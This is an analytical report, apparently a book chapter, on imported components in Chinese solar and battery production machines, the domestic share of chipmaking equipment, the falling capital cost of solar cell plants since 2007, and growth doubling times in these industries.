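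## Imported parts inside Chinese machines

Chinese toolmakers now sell complete lines abroad but still buy some important parts for them from foreign suppliers. In 2025, three Chinese companies had 91% of the world market for machines that process solar cells with lasers, and DR Laser alone had 80.4%, according to *Industry Overview*, a chapter of DR Laser's 2026 Hong Kong listing document. Yet the company says in the chapter *Financial Information* that a substantial portion of its key optical parts, including lasers, comes from overseas.

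### Core components and their suppliers

Solar factory machines need good vacuum pumps and power supplies. A pump removes air and used gas from a crystal puller or a coating machine. In a coating machine, it also draws in silicon dust and reactive gases, which wear it out. If it fails during a run, the whole batch can be ruined. Many PECVD machines use a radio-frequency power supply, which drives the plasma with a current that alternates millions of times a second. The plasma's electrical behaviour changes with the pressure and gas flow. The supply has to adjust almost instantly, or some of the power reflects back instead of reaching the gas.

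Battery machines depend more on motion control. Servo motors, which constantly correct their own position and speed, turn the rollers and move the arms, and a programmable controller coordinates them. If a coater applies slurry in separate patches to foil moving at 80 metres a minute, a controller that reacts a millisecond late will put the edge of a patch 1.3 millimetres out of place. Bearings and linear guides keep moving parts on a straight, smooth path, and sensors and cameras measure the material's position.

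The table gives rough estimates of when Chinese versions of these parts became common in solar and battery machines.

| Component | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers | Chinese parts common from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum pumps | Edwards (Britain), Leybold (Germany), Ebara (Japan) | Hanbell (Taiwanese-controlled) | Late 2010s |
| Radio-frequency power supplies | Advanced Energy, MKS (United States) | Injet, Hengyunchang | Early 2020s, still partial |
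| Fibre lasers for cutting and welding metal | IPG (United States), Trumpf (Germany) | Raycus, Max Photonics | Mid- to late 2010s |
| Ultrafast lasers | Coherent (United States), Trumpf | Huaray | Early 2020s, still partial |
| Servo motors and controllers | Siemens (Germany), Yaskawa, Mitsubishi (Japan) | Inovance | Around 2020 |
| Precision bearings and guides | THK, NSK (Japan), Schaeffler (Germany) | Several smaller makers | Still partial |
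| Industrial cameras | Basler (Germany), Cognex (United States) | Hikrobot | Late 2010s |
| Precision sensors | Keyence (Japan), Sick (Germany) | Several smaller makers | Still partial |

Toolmakers seldom disclose how much of their material spending goes to imports. The Shenzhen maker of stacking machines buys controllers, servo motors, industrial cameras and pneumatic parts as standard items, but does not say where they are made. Its largest supplier accounted for 4.7% of its purchases in 2025, and its five largest for 13.2%. So no single foreign company can have supplied much of its material by value, though small purchases from many foreign companies could still add up to a significant share.

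A Jiangsu company that makes combined roll presses and slitters made 29.8% of its purchases in 2025 from its five largest suppliers, all of them in China. They sold it rollers, machined parts, hydraulic equipment and bearings, although some of the bearings may have been foreign ones resold by a Chinese company. In 2023 its third-largest supplier was a Guangdong company that specialises in automation controls and had worked with it since 2018. This fits the estimate that Chinese motors and controllers became common around 2020.

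The heavy parts of a battery machine are probably the most often made in China, and the electronics and optics the least often. Importing these parts matters more for delivery than for cost. A toolmaker can't ship a 5-million-yuan machine without its 20,000-yuan controller, and the Jiangsu company warns that many precision optical and electronic parts take a long time to arrive. The Shenzhen company keeps a stock of common parts and reserves capacity at its suppliers.

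Changing suppliers also takes engineering work. To replace a Siemens controller with an Inovance one, engineers have to adapt the machine's program and retest it. Battery makers often specify a brand because their maintenance staff know it and already keep spare parts for it. A toolmaker might therefore use Chinese controllers in a machine for one customer and German controllers in an otherwise identical machine for another.

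### Why solar toolmakers still import lasers

China had capable laser makers before solar factories bought many lasers. In DirectIndustry's *Wuhan Raycus Fiber Laser Technologies Co.,Ltd*, the Wuhan company Raycus says it was founded in 2007 and developed the country's first 10-kilowatt industrial fibre laser in March 2013. It also claims 30% of the Chinese market for fibre lasers, which are suited to cutting and welding metal, including some of the joints in a battery.

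Making solar cells often requires an ultrafast laser, with pulses that last picoseconds (trillionths of a second) or less. A short pulse removes a film before much heat can spread into the silicon below. The distance heat spreads grows with the square root of time, so during a pulse a thousand times shorter, heat spreads only about a thirtieth as far (1 ÷ √1000). The laser has to repeat this pulse many thousands of times a second, with nearly the same energy, for months. Another Wuhan company, founded in 2009, makes ultraviolet, green and infrared solid-state lasers, which are closer to what a cell factory needs. The trade directory entry *Huaray Precision Laser Co. Ltd* lists 80 employees for the company.

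The machine also needs a galvo scanner, a pair of small motorised mirrors that steer the beam across the cell. When a mirror turns, the beam turns by twice the angle, so with a lens that focuses the beam 300 millimetres away, a mirror error of a thousandth of a degree moves the spot by about 10 micrometres. On a back-contact cell, an error several times larger could spoil the pattern.

The average price of an ultrafast laser from a leading global brand fell only 13% between 2021 and 2025, from 1.117 million yuan to 0.975 million, according to the consultancy that DR Laser hired. If Chinese lasers had been equally good and much cheaper, these foreign makers would probably have had to cut prices further or lose many sales. The prices alone do not show whether they lost many sales, but DR Laser's continued imports suggest that foreign lasers were still worth buying.

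A small loss of cell efficiency can cancel the saving on a cheaper laser. Suppose a laser processes 0.5 GW of cells a year, and the cells sell for 0.27 yuan a watt, as they did at the end of 2025. If a less stable beam lowers the cells' efficiency from 25.4% to 25.3%, the factory loses about 0.4% of its output, worth 530,000 yuan a year. Over two years, the loss exceeds the price of the foreign laser.

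Toolmakers' profit margins also affect how hard they look for cheaper parts. DR Laser had a gross margin of 45.5% in 2025, so cutting its material costs by 5% would have raised its gross profit by 5%. The Shenzhen maker of stacking machines had a gross margin of 17.1%. If materials made up 83% of its cost of sales, as they did at DR Laser, the same cut would have raised its gross profit by 20%. Price competition has therefore probably pushed battery toolmakers towards Chinese parts faster than it has pushed DR Laser.

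### The machine tools behind the parts

Toolmakers and their suppliers use machine tools to cut and grind frames, rollers and other precision parts. Errors in a machine tool carry over into the parts it makes. If a grinder's guide rail bends by 5 micrometres, the grinder may leave a similar curve in a coater's slot, which must not vary by more than about 2 micrometres. Heat also causes errors, because a one-metre steel part grows by about 12 micrometres when it warms by 1 °C. The best machine tools combine stiff frames, very straight guides and controls that correct for heat.

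According to a widely repeated industry estimate, Chinese companies supplied about 82% of the country's low-end computer-controlled machine tools in 2018, 65% of mid-range ones and only 6% of high-end ones. Those shares have probably risen since. Industry studies differ on where mid-range ends and high-end begins, so the 6% is better evidence of a large gap than of its exact size.

Wuxi Lead used imported machine tools to make some of its largest parts. According to a company profile from the business database EMIS, it had more than 40 computer-controlled machining centres, including several imported gantry machines, in which a bridge carries the cutting tool over a large workpiece. This description is probably at least eight years old, because the profile mentions a quality certificate under a 2008 standard that went out of use in 2018.

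The Jiangsu roll-press maker bought all its main machine tools, including gantry grinders and machining centres, from suppliers in China. Some of these tools may still have been made abroad, because a Chinese dealer can sell a German or Japanese grinder. The purchases suggest at most that a company can now equip a workshop for rollers 1.5 metres wide without ordering directly from abroad.

Imported machine tools add little to the price of the machines they help to make. Suppose Lead owned 50 imported machining centres that cost 5 million yuan each and lasted ten years. They would cost 25 million yuan a year, less than 0.2% of Lead's 2025 revenue. Lead's suppliers also have machine tools, but even ten times that sum would be less than 2% of Lead's revenue. If imports stopped, owners could keep using their machine tools as long as they could get spare parts, but an equipment maker needs new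 lasers and pumps for every order.

### How much of a production line is Chinese

The domestic content of a line is what remains of its price after subtracting imported machines and the imported parts inside Chinese ones. Suppose Chinese toolmakers supply 95% of a line by value, parts make up half of a machine's price, and 30% of those parts by value are imported. Imported parts then account for 15% of the price of each Chinese machine, and the line's domestic content is about 81% (0.95 × 0.85).

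This calculation treats parts from Chinese suppliers as wholly Chinese, although a Chinese servo drive may contain foreign chips. If 10% of the value of those parts is also imported, the domestic content of the line falls to 77%. Any Chinese parts inside the foreign machines would raise that share slightly.

DR Laser's accounts provide a figure to replace one of the assumptions. In 2025 the company used materials worth 919.7 million yuan and had revenue of 2,031.2 million yuan, so materials came to 45% of the price of its machines. It does not disclose what percentage of those materials it imported, so the table shows the result for different percentages. The last column assumes that every Chinese machine in the line has the same mix of parts as DR Laser's.

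| Imported share of materials | Domestic content of a DR Laser machine | Domestic content of a line with 95% Chinese machines |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 95% | 91% |
| 30% | 86% | 82% |
| 50% | 77% | 73% |
| 100% | 55% | 52% |

The last row is a minimum, and DR Laser's figure must be well above it because its machines also contain metal frames, wiring and other parts that are easy to buy in China. The uncertainty about imports affects the result far more than the exact share of materials does. Changing the materials share from 50% to 45% raises the result by about one percentage point, while changing the imported share from 30% to 50% lowers it by about nine.

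DR Laser probably imports more of its material than most solar toolmakers, because a laser machine has an expensive imported part at its centre. But solar-cell laser machines made up only 2.5 billion yuan of the 93.2 billion yuan world market for cell and module machines in 2025. Even if the makers of laser machines imported all their materials, the domestic content of the whole market would fall by only about 1.2 percentage points. The pumps, power supplies and controls in the other machines affect domestic content much more.

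Maxwell's printing lines provide a partial check on the assumption that imported parts make up 15% of a machine's price. In 2017 a German solar simulator cost about 7% of the average price of a two-lane Maxwell line, and other imported parts could easily have brought the total to 15%. Chinese pumps, motors and cameras have become more common since then, so the imported share of a new line's price may well be lower in 2026.

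Domestic content also depends on prices. If a toolmaker puts imported parts worth 1.5 million yuan into a machine and sells it for 10 million, the domestic content is 85%. If a glut forces the price down to 7 million, the domestic share falls to 79%, although the machine is the same. A high-margin company such as DR Laser looks more self-sufficient by this measure than a low-margin company that buys the same foreign parts.

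### Chipmaking machines

Chinese toolmakers have replaced a much smaller share of imported chipmaking machines. Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026) puts the domestic share at 23.2% in 2025, up from 8% in 2021. The China Semiconductor Industry Association puts the 2025 share at 35%, up ten percentage points from 2024, according to van Gerven's *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (2026).

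The two estimates may cover different buyers. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC also have chip factories in China, and they buy mostly foreign machines. If Chinese-owned chipmakers bought 66% of the equipment, including all the Chinese machines, a 23.2% share of the whole market would be 35% of their purchases (23.2 ÷ 0.66).

Leaving out some machines would have a similar effect. If lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto a wafer, account for a quarter of spending and nearly all come from abroad, excluding them would raise Yole's 23.2% to about 31%. Timing could also explain some of the gap, if the association counts new orders and Yole counts revenue. The association's estimate covers equipment made in China, which may include machines from foreign-owned factories there.

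The association's figures may not measure shares by value, because 18% seems too high for lithography. ASML of the Netherlands dominates the market and sells China machines worth billions of euros a year, so Chinese companies would need very large sales to reach 18%. The association may count the number of machines instead, or include simpler lithography machines for packaging chips. Yole's lower figure is probably closer to the domestic share by value.

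China replaced imports more slowly in chipmaking, partly because the tolerances are tighter. Maxwell's solar printers place a second layer of silver to within 5 micrometres, while the layers of an advanced chip must line up to within a few nanometres, about a thousandth of that. A chip also goes through several hundred process steps or more, compared with about a dozen for a solar cell. If every step spoils 0.1% of the product, a 12-step process yields 99% good cells, but a 500-step process yields 61% good chips (0.999⁵⁰⁰).

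Chipmakers also risk more than solar manufacturers when they try a new machine. A batch of 2,400 solar cells, at 8 watts each and 0.27 yuan a watt, is worth about 5,000 yuan. A batch of 25 finished chip wafers at $3,000 each, a plausible price for an older type of chip, is worth about 520,000 yuan, about 100 times as much. A solar manufacturer can usually measure its cells within a day or so. A chipmaker may have to wait two or three months for finished chips, and then work out which of several hundred steps caused a fault. Companies that build chipmaking machines therefore get fewer chances each year to improve them.

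The differences between types of chip machine support this explanation. Measuring machines, like solar simulators, are hard for a buyer to judge in a trial. The association puts their domestic share at only 25%, compared with more than 40% for etching and thin-film deposition machines. Yole also finds that Chinese companies are gaining quickly in etching and deposition but more slowly in measurement and inspection.

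Chinese furnaces have advanced especially far. Van Gerven writes that oxidation and diffusion furnaces from the Chinese toolmaker Naura make up more than 60% of the equipment on the 28-nanometre lines of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. This presumably means more than 60% of the furnaces, since furnaces can't be 60% of all the machines in a chip factory. Solar plants use similar furnaces, and Naura grew partly out of SevenStar.

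Foreign export controls have both hurt and helped Chinese chip toolmakers. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China, and of parts to Chinese companies developing such machines. Japan and the Netherlands added restrictions in 2023. Chinese chip toolmakers lost access to some of the foreign parts that solar toolmakers could still buy until good Chinese versions were available. Chipmakers in China also hurried to buy foreign machines while they could, which held down the market share of Chinese machines. But the controls gave these chipmakers a strong reason to test Chinese machines they had previously ignored.

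The controls cannot explain why chips started so far behind. Yole put the domestic share at only 8% in 2021, a year before the main American restrictions, when Chinese companies already supplied most types of solar machine. The share then rose by almost four percentage points a year, so the controls and Beijing's response may have sped up substitution overall.

The domestic share has also risen recently partly because of which factories are expanding. Yole points to the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC, whose new plants need many etching and deposition machines. Chinese toolmakers are strong in both, so the domestic share can rise even if they make no progress with lithography.

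Beijing reportedly now approves a chipmaker's expansion only if at least half of the new equipment comes from Chinese suppliers. Yole still expects the domestic share to reach only 39% by 2030, which suggests that the rule has exceptions, does not apply to foreign-owned factories, or counts equipment differently than Yole does. Even under a strict rule, a chipmaker might meet the 50% quota with Chinese furnaces, etchers and cleaning equipment and still be unable to start production without a lithography machine from ASML.

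## What Chinese machines did to the cost of a factory

A solar cell plant cost about $1,250 million per GW of annual capacity in 2007 and about $47 million in 2024. Chinese toolmakers took over most of the market during that period, but their machines explain only part of the fall in cost. Cells also became larger and more efficient, machines became faster, and most new plants were built in China, where construction is cheap.

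### Capital cost per GW since 2007

The 2007 figures come from de la Tour and colleagues, who adapted them from two industry studies. A plant with 100 MW of annual capacity cost $95 million if it made ingots and wafers, $125 million if it made cells, or $25 million if it made modules. These investment costs are for a whole plant, so they presumably include buildings. LDK's plan from about 2006 supports the wafer figure. The planned cost was €58 million for 75 MW, which is about €770 million per GW, or close to $1 billion at the exchange rate of the time.

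In *The capital intensity of photovoltaics manufacturing* (2015), Powell, Fu and colleagues modelled the cost of a new factory in the United States, using prices they collected from toolmakers and manufacturers in late 2014. The wafer, cell and module plants would together cost $680 million per GW including buildings, or $1,010 million with polysilicon production included. Cell-making accounted for about 30% of the larger figure, or roughly $300 million.

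In 2024, the machines alone cost 142 million yuan per GW for a TOPCon cell line and 49 million for a TOPCon module line, according to the China Photovoltaic Industry Association's *中国光伏产业发展路线图（2024-2025 年）* (2025). The roadmap lists wafer machines at 44,000 yuan per tonne of annual ingot capacity and 200,000 yuan per million wafers sliced. If each wafer becomes an 8.4-watt cell, 1 GW needs 119 million wafers, or about 1,725 tonnes of silicon at 69 wafers per kilogram. The pullers and related machines then cost 76 million yuan and the saws 24 million, or 100 million in total.

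Three Chinese projects show what whole cell plants were expected to cost. In 2020 Tongwei planned to spend about 4 billion yuan on each of the first two 7.5 GW phases of a new site (PV Tech, *Tongwei investing US$2.86 billion in new 30GW solar cell manufacturing hub*). HY Solar budgeted 5.5 billion yuan ($760 million) for a 16 GW TOPCon cell project in Inner Mongolia (Xiao, 2024, *HY Solar plans 16GW TOPCon cell project in Inner Mongolia*). CECEP Solar budgeted 1 billion yuan for a 3 GW TOPCon plant in Shandong (EnergyTrend, 2025).

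| Year | Plant | Capital cost per GW | In US dollars | Buildings included? |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2007 | Wafers | – | $950 million | Presumably |
| 2007 | Cells | – | $1,250 million | Presumably |
| 2007 | Modules | – | $250 million | Presumably |
| 2014 | Wafers, cells and modules, US model | – | $680 million | Yes |
| 2014 | Cells only, US model | – | about $300 million | Yes |
| 2020 | Cells, Tongwei | 533 million yuan | $76 million | Presumably |
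| 2024 | Wafers, Chinese average | about 100 million yuan | $14 million | No |
| 2024 | Cells, Chinese average (TOPCon) | 142 million yuan | $20 million | No |
| 2024 | Modules, Chinese average (TOPCon) | 49 million yuan | $7 million | No |
| 2024 | Cells, HY Solar | 344 million yuan | $47 million | Presumably |
| 2025 | Cells, CECEP | 333 million yuan | $46 million | Presumably |

The wafer and module figures for 2007 and 2024 are not directly comparable, because the later ones leave out buildings. Wafer plants have probably become cheaper at least as fast as cell plants, since manufacturers now need far less silicon per watt. The change for module plants is harder to judge. Chinese manufacturers had saved money on equipment by soldering by hand, as an analyst at GTM Research noted in PV Tech's *PV module costs to fall to 36c per watt by 2017*. Their plants may therefore have cost less than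 the $25 million for 100 MW. Today's module lines are much more automated, and the association says all their main machines are made in China.

Polysilicon allows a cleaner comparison because both figures cover the whole plant. Capacity for 1,000 tonnes a year cost $140 million in 2007, almost 13 times the 2024 cost of 80 million yuan ($11 million). None of the fall came from larger or more efficient cells. Machines make up 55–60% of the cost of a Chinese polysilicon plant.

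### The 26-fold fall for cell plants

HY Solar's budget works out at $47.5 million per GW, about 1/26 of the 2007 figure. The comparison is rough because the 2007 figure is for a small, generic plant, while HY Solar's is for a very large one that was still only planned. Chinese local governments often help to pay for factory buildings, so the budget may leave out some construction costs. HY Solar's group also makes production machines, so it may be able to equip a plant more cheaply than an outsider could. But CECEP's budget per GW is almost the same for a much smaller plant.

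Exchange rates make little difference to the fall in cost. A dollar bought about 7.6 yuan in 2007 and 7.2 in 2024, so the cost per GW fell about 28-fold in yuan. Inflation matters more, because American consumer prices rose by about half over the period. In 2024 dollars, the 2007 plant would cost almost $1.9 billion per GW, and the fall would be about 40-fold.

The change in cell design works in the same direction. Cells in 2007 were simpler than PERC cells, and a TOPCon line needs more machines than a PERC line. In 2024 the association put PERC machines at 124 million yuan per GW, 13% less than TOPCon machines. Heterojunction machines cost 322 million yuan per GW and back-contact machines about 300 million. If HY Solar had chosen heterojunction, with the rest of its budget unchanged, its plant would have cost about $72 million per GW, and the cost per GW would have fallen by a factor of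 17.

The cost of machines has probably fallen faster than the cost of the rest of the plant. At the association's average price, machines would account for 41% of HY Solar's budget (142 ÷ 344). If they made up more than 41% of a cell plant's cost in 2007, which is likely, their cost per GW has fallen by a factor of more than 26.

### More watts, more wafers or lower prices?

A typical cell in 2007 measured 156 millimetres across and was about 16% efficient, so it delivered about 3.9 watts. A TOPCon cell that is 182 millimetres across and 25.4% efficient delivers 8.4 watts, so the same number of wafers yields 2.2 times as much capacity. CECEP seems to plan even larger cells. EnergyTrend gives CECEP's annual output as 272 billion cells, which must be a thousand times too high. If the correct figure is 272 million, each cell would deliver about 11 watts, as cells 210 millimetres across do.

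The rest of the fall, a factor of about 12, has to come from a lower plant cost for each wafer the plant can process in a year. That cost was about $4.90 in 2007 ($1.25 × 3.9) and would be about $0.40 at HY Solar's plant ($0.0475 × 8.4).

Faster machines explain much of this. Suntech's 25 MW line of 2004 would have processed about 700 wafers an hour running without a break, while Maxwell's two-lane printing line could handle 5,500 in 2018. Lines had probably become faster by 2007, so the gain since then may be closer to fourfold than to seven- or eightfold. The interviewer in TaiyangNews' *Examining TOPCon, BC, And Solar Manufacturing Innovations* credits Leadmicro with a machine that treats the edges of 40,000 wafers an hour, enough for almost 3 GW of cells a year.

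| Cause | Approximate reduction in cost per GW, 2007–2024 |
|---|---:|
| More watts per wafer | 2.2 times |
| More wafers an hour on each line | 4–7 times |
| Lower price of a line and its building | 1.7–3 times |

The three factors multiply to about 26 (2.2 × 7 × 1.7), so a larger gain from speed leaves a smaller one for price. The last row includes cheaper buildings and construction labour as well as cheaper machines, and China's lower building costs could account for much of the reduction in that row. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found in 2024 that solar, wind and battery factories in the United States and Europe typically cost 70–130% more per unit of capacity than in China. If the 2007 figure describes a Western plant, the move to China alone could have roughly halved the cost.

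Maxwell's prices also show little sign that the same printing capacity became cheaper. Customers paid about 1,900 yuan for each wafer per hour of capacity in 2015, if Maxwell's one-lane lines were already as fast then as they were later. They paid about 2,000 yuan in 2017 and 2,100 for a two-lane line in early 2018, although the later lines did more. At the 2017 price, printing lines cost about 46 million yuan per GW with 5-watt cells and would cost about 27 million with 8.4-watt cells. The lower figure is about a fifth of the 2024 cost of all the machines in a TOPCon line, a plausible share for printing. Printers may therefore have become no cheaper per wafer since 2017, even though their cost per GW has fallen by 40%.

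A furnace is cheaper to speed up than a printing line. Laplace nearly doubled its furnace's speed by putting two wafers in each slot, which probably added little to the price, whereas Maxwell had to add a second lane with its own printers. In Powell and colleagues' example from crystal growing, an American factory that cast silicon in blocks cost about $100 million per GW less than one that pulled single crystals, because casting furnaces had a higher output.

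Manufacturers also spend some of the savings on better machines. In 2024 crystal pullers processed 12% more silicon per crucible than in 2023, but the cost of pulling equipment per tonne fell only 4%. The industry association says automation raised the investment needed.

### Battery factories

No comparable series exists for batteries, but total equipment sales give a rough average machine cost per GWh. Toolmakers sold 288 billion yuan of battery machines worldwide in 2021–2025. Battery makers' effective capacity grew from about 0.6 TWh to 3.0 TWh over the same period, so each added GWh took about 120 million yuan ($17 million) of machines, not counting buildings.

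This average may be too high because some of the machines replaced old ones or upgraded existing lines. Factory closures also raise it, since they reduce the net increase in capacity but not past sales. The cost per GWh of announced capacity would be lower, because effective capacity is usually less than what companies announce. But the sales figures could also make the average too low, because they leave out machines that customers had received but not yet accepted, and any that battery makers built for themselves.

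The five-year average also hides a steep fall in cost. If capacity grew by the same 38% every year, machines cost about 190 million yuan per GWh in 2021 and 77 million in 2025. These yearly figures are much less reliable than the average, because growth was certainly less regular and a machine sold in one year may add capacity in another.

Northvolt's 2019 order of 1.9 billion yuan of machines from Wuxi Lead gives one check on the cost. If the machines were all for the 16 GWh factory in Skellefteå, they cost 119 million yuan per GWh. But Lead did not necessarily supply every machine the factory needed. Assembly machines made up about a third of the world's spending on battery equipment in 2025. If Northvolt ordered only those from Lead, a complete set would have cost about 350 million yuan per GWh.

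In 2022 CATL announced a budget of €7.34 billion, including buildings, for a 100 GWh factory in Hungary, or about 510 million yuan per GWh at the time. If machines make up 40% of that, as in HY Solar's cell plant, they would cost about 200 million yuan per GWh. Both projects suggest that an average of 120 million yuan per GWh is too low for factories planned in Europe before 2023, but it could still be right as a world average that includes cheaper Chinese factories and later years.

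### The same factory in different countries

The IEA's *Surging investment in manufacturing of clean energy technologies is supporting economic growth* compares factory costs by region, using plant-level assessments of more than 750 factories. It found that factories cost 70–130% more in the United States and Europe than in China, and 20–30% more in India. These figures leave out differences in the cost of capital. Industrial Info Resources quotes a wider range from the IEA for the United States and Europe, 70–195%, perhaps because that range covers more technologies.

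Buildings account for more of the gap than machines do. SolarPower Europe (2025), the European industry association, estimates that equipment costs 40% more in Europe than in China, and that buildings and facilities cost 110% more. Machines make up 41% of HY Solar's budget for its plant. If the company built the plant in Europe, and machines cost 40% more and everything else 110% more, the total would be 81% higher (0.41 × 40% + 0.59 × 110%), which is within the IEA's range. Machines would account for only a fifth of the extra cost.

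A European factory may buy Chinese machines and pay extra for shipping, safety certification and visiting engineers, or it may buy European machines that last longer. The 40% therefore does not mean that European machines cost 40% more than equivalent Chinese ones. A machine that costs 40% more but lasts ten years instead of seven costs about the same per year before interest. But the switch from PERC to TOPCon made some machines obsolete much sooner than that, so their owners gained little from extra durability.

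The cost of finance can matter as much as the price of the machines. A company that repays a loan in equal instalments over seven years pays 16.7% of the loan each year at 4% interest, and 23.3% at 14%. The higher rate raises its payments by 40%, as much as if the whole plant had cost 40% more. Powell and colleagues used 14% as a typical cost of capital for a solar manufacturer, counting both loans and shareholders' money. A Chinese company with loans from a state-owned bank could pay much less.

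### Delivery and installation

The Chinese manufacturer CECEP planned to build its cell plant within five months. It registered the project in April 2024, but construction began only in March 2025 and was due to end in July, according to TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets* (2025). The first of the main machines arrived on 13 May and trial production was due to start in July, which left less than three months to install and adjust them. CECEP planned to buy its 141 machines in stages, so it did not expect the whole 3 GW to be ready at once.

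Larger projects take longer. Tongwei planned to start building its first 7.5 GW phase before March 2020 and finish it during 2021. HY Solar's first phase, of 10 GW, was due to start in 2025, about a year after the company announced it. Polysilicon plants take even longer. Powell and colleagues report that some take 18 to 36 months.

Battery factories also open soon after the money is spent. Electrek (2024), citing the IEA, reports that about 70% of the world's investment in battery factories in 2023 went into plants due to open in 2024, compared with 40% for clean energy factories in general. This is an indirect measure of speed, because some of those plants had been under construction for years. Northvolt took almost three years from its order with Lead to its first cell, partly because of the pandemic.

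European toolmakers seem to be slower. *Global PV equipment market to reach 2.6 times current size by 2035* (pv magazine, 2026) describes a study by two German research institutes for the engineering association VDMA. According to the article, the study lists longer response times, higher capital costs and fewer turnkey lines among European suppliers' disadvantages, and reliability, stable processes and long-lived equipment among their strengths. VDMA represents European toolmakers, so it had little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses.

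Fast delivery is especially valuable in a boom. Suppose a 3 GW plant costs 1 billion yuan and earns a gross profit of 0.1 yuan per watt. If it opens six months earlier, it earns an extra 150 million yuan, or 15% of its cost. In a glut, the same plant might earn nothing by opening early.

### How much the machines mattered

Many accounts of China's solar industry give other causes more weight. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, emphasises land subsidies, cheap loans and binding targets for solar installation. IEA (2024) points to larger factories, a bigger home market, and companies that make several products along the supply chain. A study reported by I-Connect007 found that six factors each accounted for more than a tenth of the 97% fall in module costs between 1980 and 2012. Research mattered most in the early years, and larger factories became more important later.

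Between 2007 and 2014, the cost of a cell plant fell about fourfold, from $1,250 million to roughly $300 million per GW. But the 2014 figure is for an American factory, and Chinese toolmakers began to win most orders for cell machines in China only around the middle of the 2010s or later. Competition from them may have pushed down foreign toolmakers' prices before then, but the equipment bust of 2011–2012 probably lowered them more, because toolmakers were desperate for orders.

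The cost fell by about another factor of six between 2014 and 2024, while Chinese toolmakers took over. But watts per wafer rose about 1.9-fold, and building in China instead of the United States probably cut the cost by a further factor of 1.7 to 2.3. That leaves a factor of only about 1.4 to 2 for faster and cheaper machines and larger plants. This understates the machines' contribution, because TOPCon cells take extra steps to make and some of the saving from building in China also comes from cheaper machines. Even so, Chinese machines can't account for most of the fall since 2007.

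Finance was essential to the early expansion. Powell and colleagues calculated that a solar manufacturer with an operating margin of 15% and as much debt as equity could expand its capacity by about 19% a year, but the industry's capacity grew by 51% a year from 2003 to 2013. To grow that fast at the same ratio of debt to equity, the manufacturer would have needed to cut its plant's cost relative to sales by about 75%. Suntech borrowed heavily to expand and went bankrupt. Cheaper plants have since helped less than their cost per GW suggests, because the price of cells has also collapsed. Bruegel reports that since 2024 Chinese manufacturers have had to fund at least 30% of a project with equity, so Beijing evidently considers easy credit part of the overcapacity problem.

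The regional comparison is weaker evidence against the idea that Chinese machines lowered costs, because factories abroad can buy them too. If a toolmaker halves its prices, equipment costs can fall in both Texas and Jiangsu while the gap between them stays small.

Today's cell prices would be impossible if plants still cost what they did in 2007. A plant that cost $1,250 million per GW and ran at full output for seven years would add about 18 US cents to the cost of each watt. That is almost five times the price of a TOPCon cell at the end of 2025 (0.27 yuan, or about 3.8 cents). Even the American plant of 2014 would add more than 4 cents, while HY Solar's plant would add 0.7 cents.

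But the saving from Chinese machines alone is much smaller. If the machines in a TOPCon plant cost twice as much, HY Solar's budget would rise by 41%. Spread over seven years, the increase would add about 0.02 yuan to the cost of each watt, or 7.5% of the price at the end of 2025. If the plant ran at only 56% of capacity, the share that demand could fill that year, the increase would add about 13%. No published price comparison shows whether foreign machines would cost twice as much. SolarPower Europe's 40% premium for equipment would raise the budget by only about 17%, although foreign toolmakers might charge more if they had no Chinese competitors.

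Machines affect running costs as well as the cost of the plant. Running costs make up 70–98% of total production costs for clean energy technologies, according to Green Building Africa's *Booming investment in the manufacturing of solar PV and batteries*, which reproduces an IEA announcement. In wafers and polysilicon, energy and labour account for 65% of the production cost gap, so better machines could close only part of it. In batteries, more efficient manufacturing and automation account for over 40% of China's cost advantage over Europe, according to IEA's *Strengthening supply chains can improve resilience and reduce economic security risks*. Some of that efficiency comes from experienced staff, as Northvolt's failure with Lead's machines suggests. But a battery maker may save more if its toolmaker adjusts the coater well, so that it wastes less material, than if it gets a discount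 on the coater.

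## How fast an industry that makes its own machines grew

World capacity for making lithium-ion batteries grew by 38% a year from 2020 to 2025, so it doubled every 2.2 years. Doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g), where g is the yearly growth rate (here 0.693 ÷ 0.322). Some researchers who study the economic effects of AI use doubling time to estimate how fast robots could build more robots and factories. China's experience is a partial check on those estimates because an industry and the makers of its machines grew quickly together there.

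### Doubling times

| Quantity | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| World battery capacity | 2020–2025 | 38% | 2.2 |
| World battery shipments | 2020–2025 | 48% | 1.8 |
| World sales of battery machines | 2015–2025 | 24.7% | 3.1 |
| World solar capacity | 2003–2013 | 51% | 1.7 |
| World solar cell shipments | 2021–2025 | 35% | 2.3 |
| World sales of solar machines | 2013–2023 | 24.8% | 3.1 |
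| S.C New Energy's revenue | 2019–2024 | 50% | 1.7 |
| Printing lines shipped by Maxwell | 2015–2017 | 116% | 0.9 |
| Laplace's revenue | 2021–2025 | 169% | 0.7 |

Sales of machines grew more slowly than the factories' output, partly because machines became cheaper per unit of capacity. Toolmakers' revenue from battery machines rose by only 44% between 2021 and 2025. But if the cost of these machines per GWh fell by 10% a year, those sold in 2025 could equip 2.2 times as much capacity as those sold in 2021.

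The measured growth rate can depend heavily on the starting year. Solar machine sales doubled every 3.1 years between 2013, near the bottom of the equipment bust, and 2023. But if the estimates for 2011 and 2023 cover the same machines, sales in 2023 were only 24% higher than at their 2011 peak, which is equivalent to doubling every 38 years.

Solar also grew faster in the years when Chinese factories imported most of their machines. A small industry can double with a few new plants, so this doesn't mean that making machines at home slowed growth. Yearly cell shipments rose by 487 GW between 2021 and 2025, more than a thousand times Suntech's output in 2007. But growth rates alone don't support the idea that an industry speeds up once it makes its own machines.

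Some toolmakers grew much faster than their market. Maxwell shipped 24 printing lines in 2015 and 110 in 2016, and Laplace's revenue rose almost 29-fold in the two years to 2023. But both started small and could take orders from older suppliers. They are also among the companies that succeeded, so their growth is weak evidence of how fast all toolmakers together could expand. Wuxi Lead was already large in 2022, and its revenue in 2025 was only 4% higher than in 2022.

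Staff numbers can be a better guide than revenue to how much a toolmaker is building. In 2024, S.C New Energy's revenue more than doubled, but it made 61% fewer units and its workforce shrank by about 40%.

### Why machine sales swing harder than output

Manufacturers buy machines to add capacity and to replace old equipment. Suppose an industry starts the year with capacity K, increases it by a fraction g and replaces a fraction d. It then needs machines for K(g + d) units of capacity. If machines cost c per unit, toolmakers' yearly sales are:

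S = cK(g + d)

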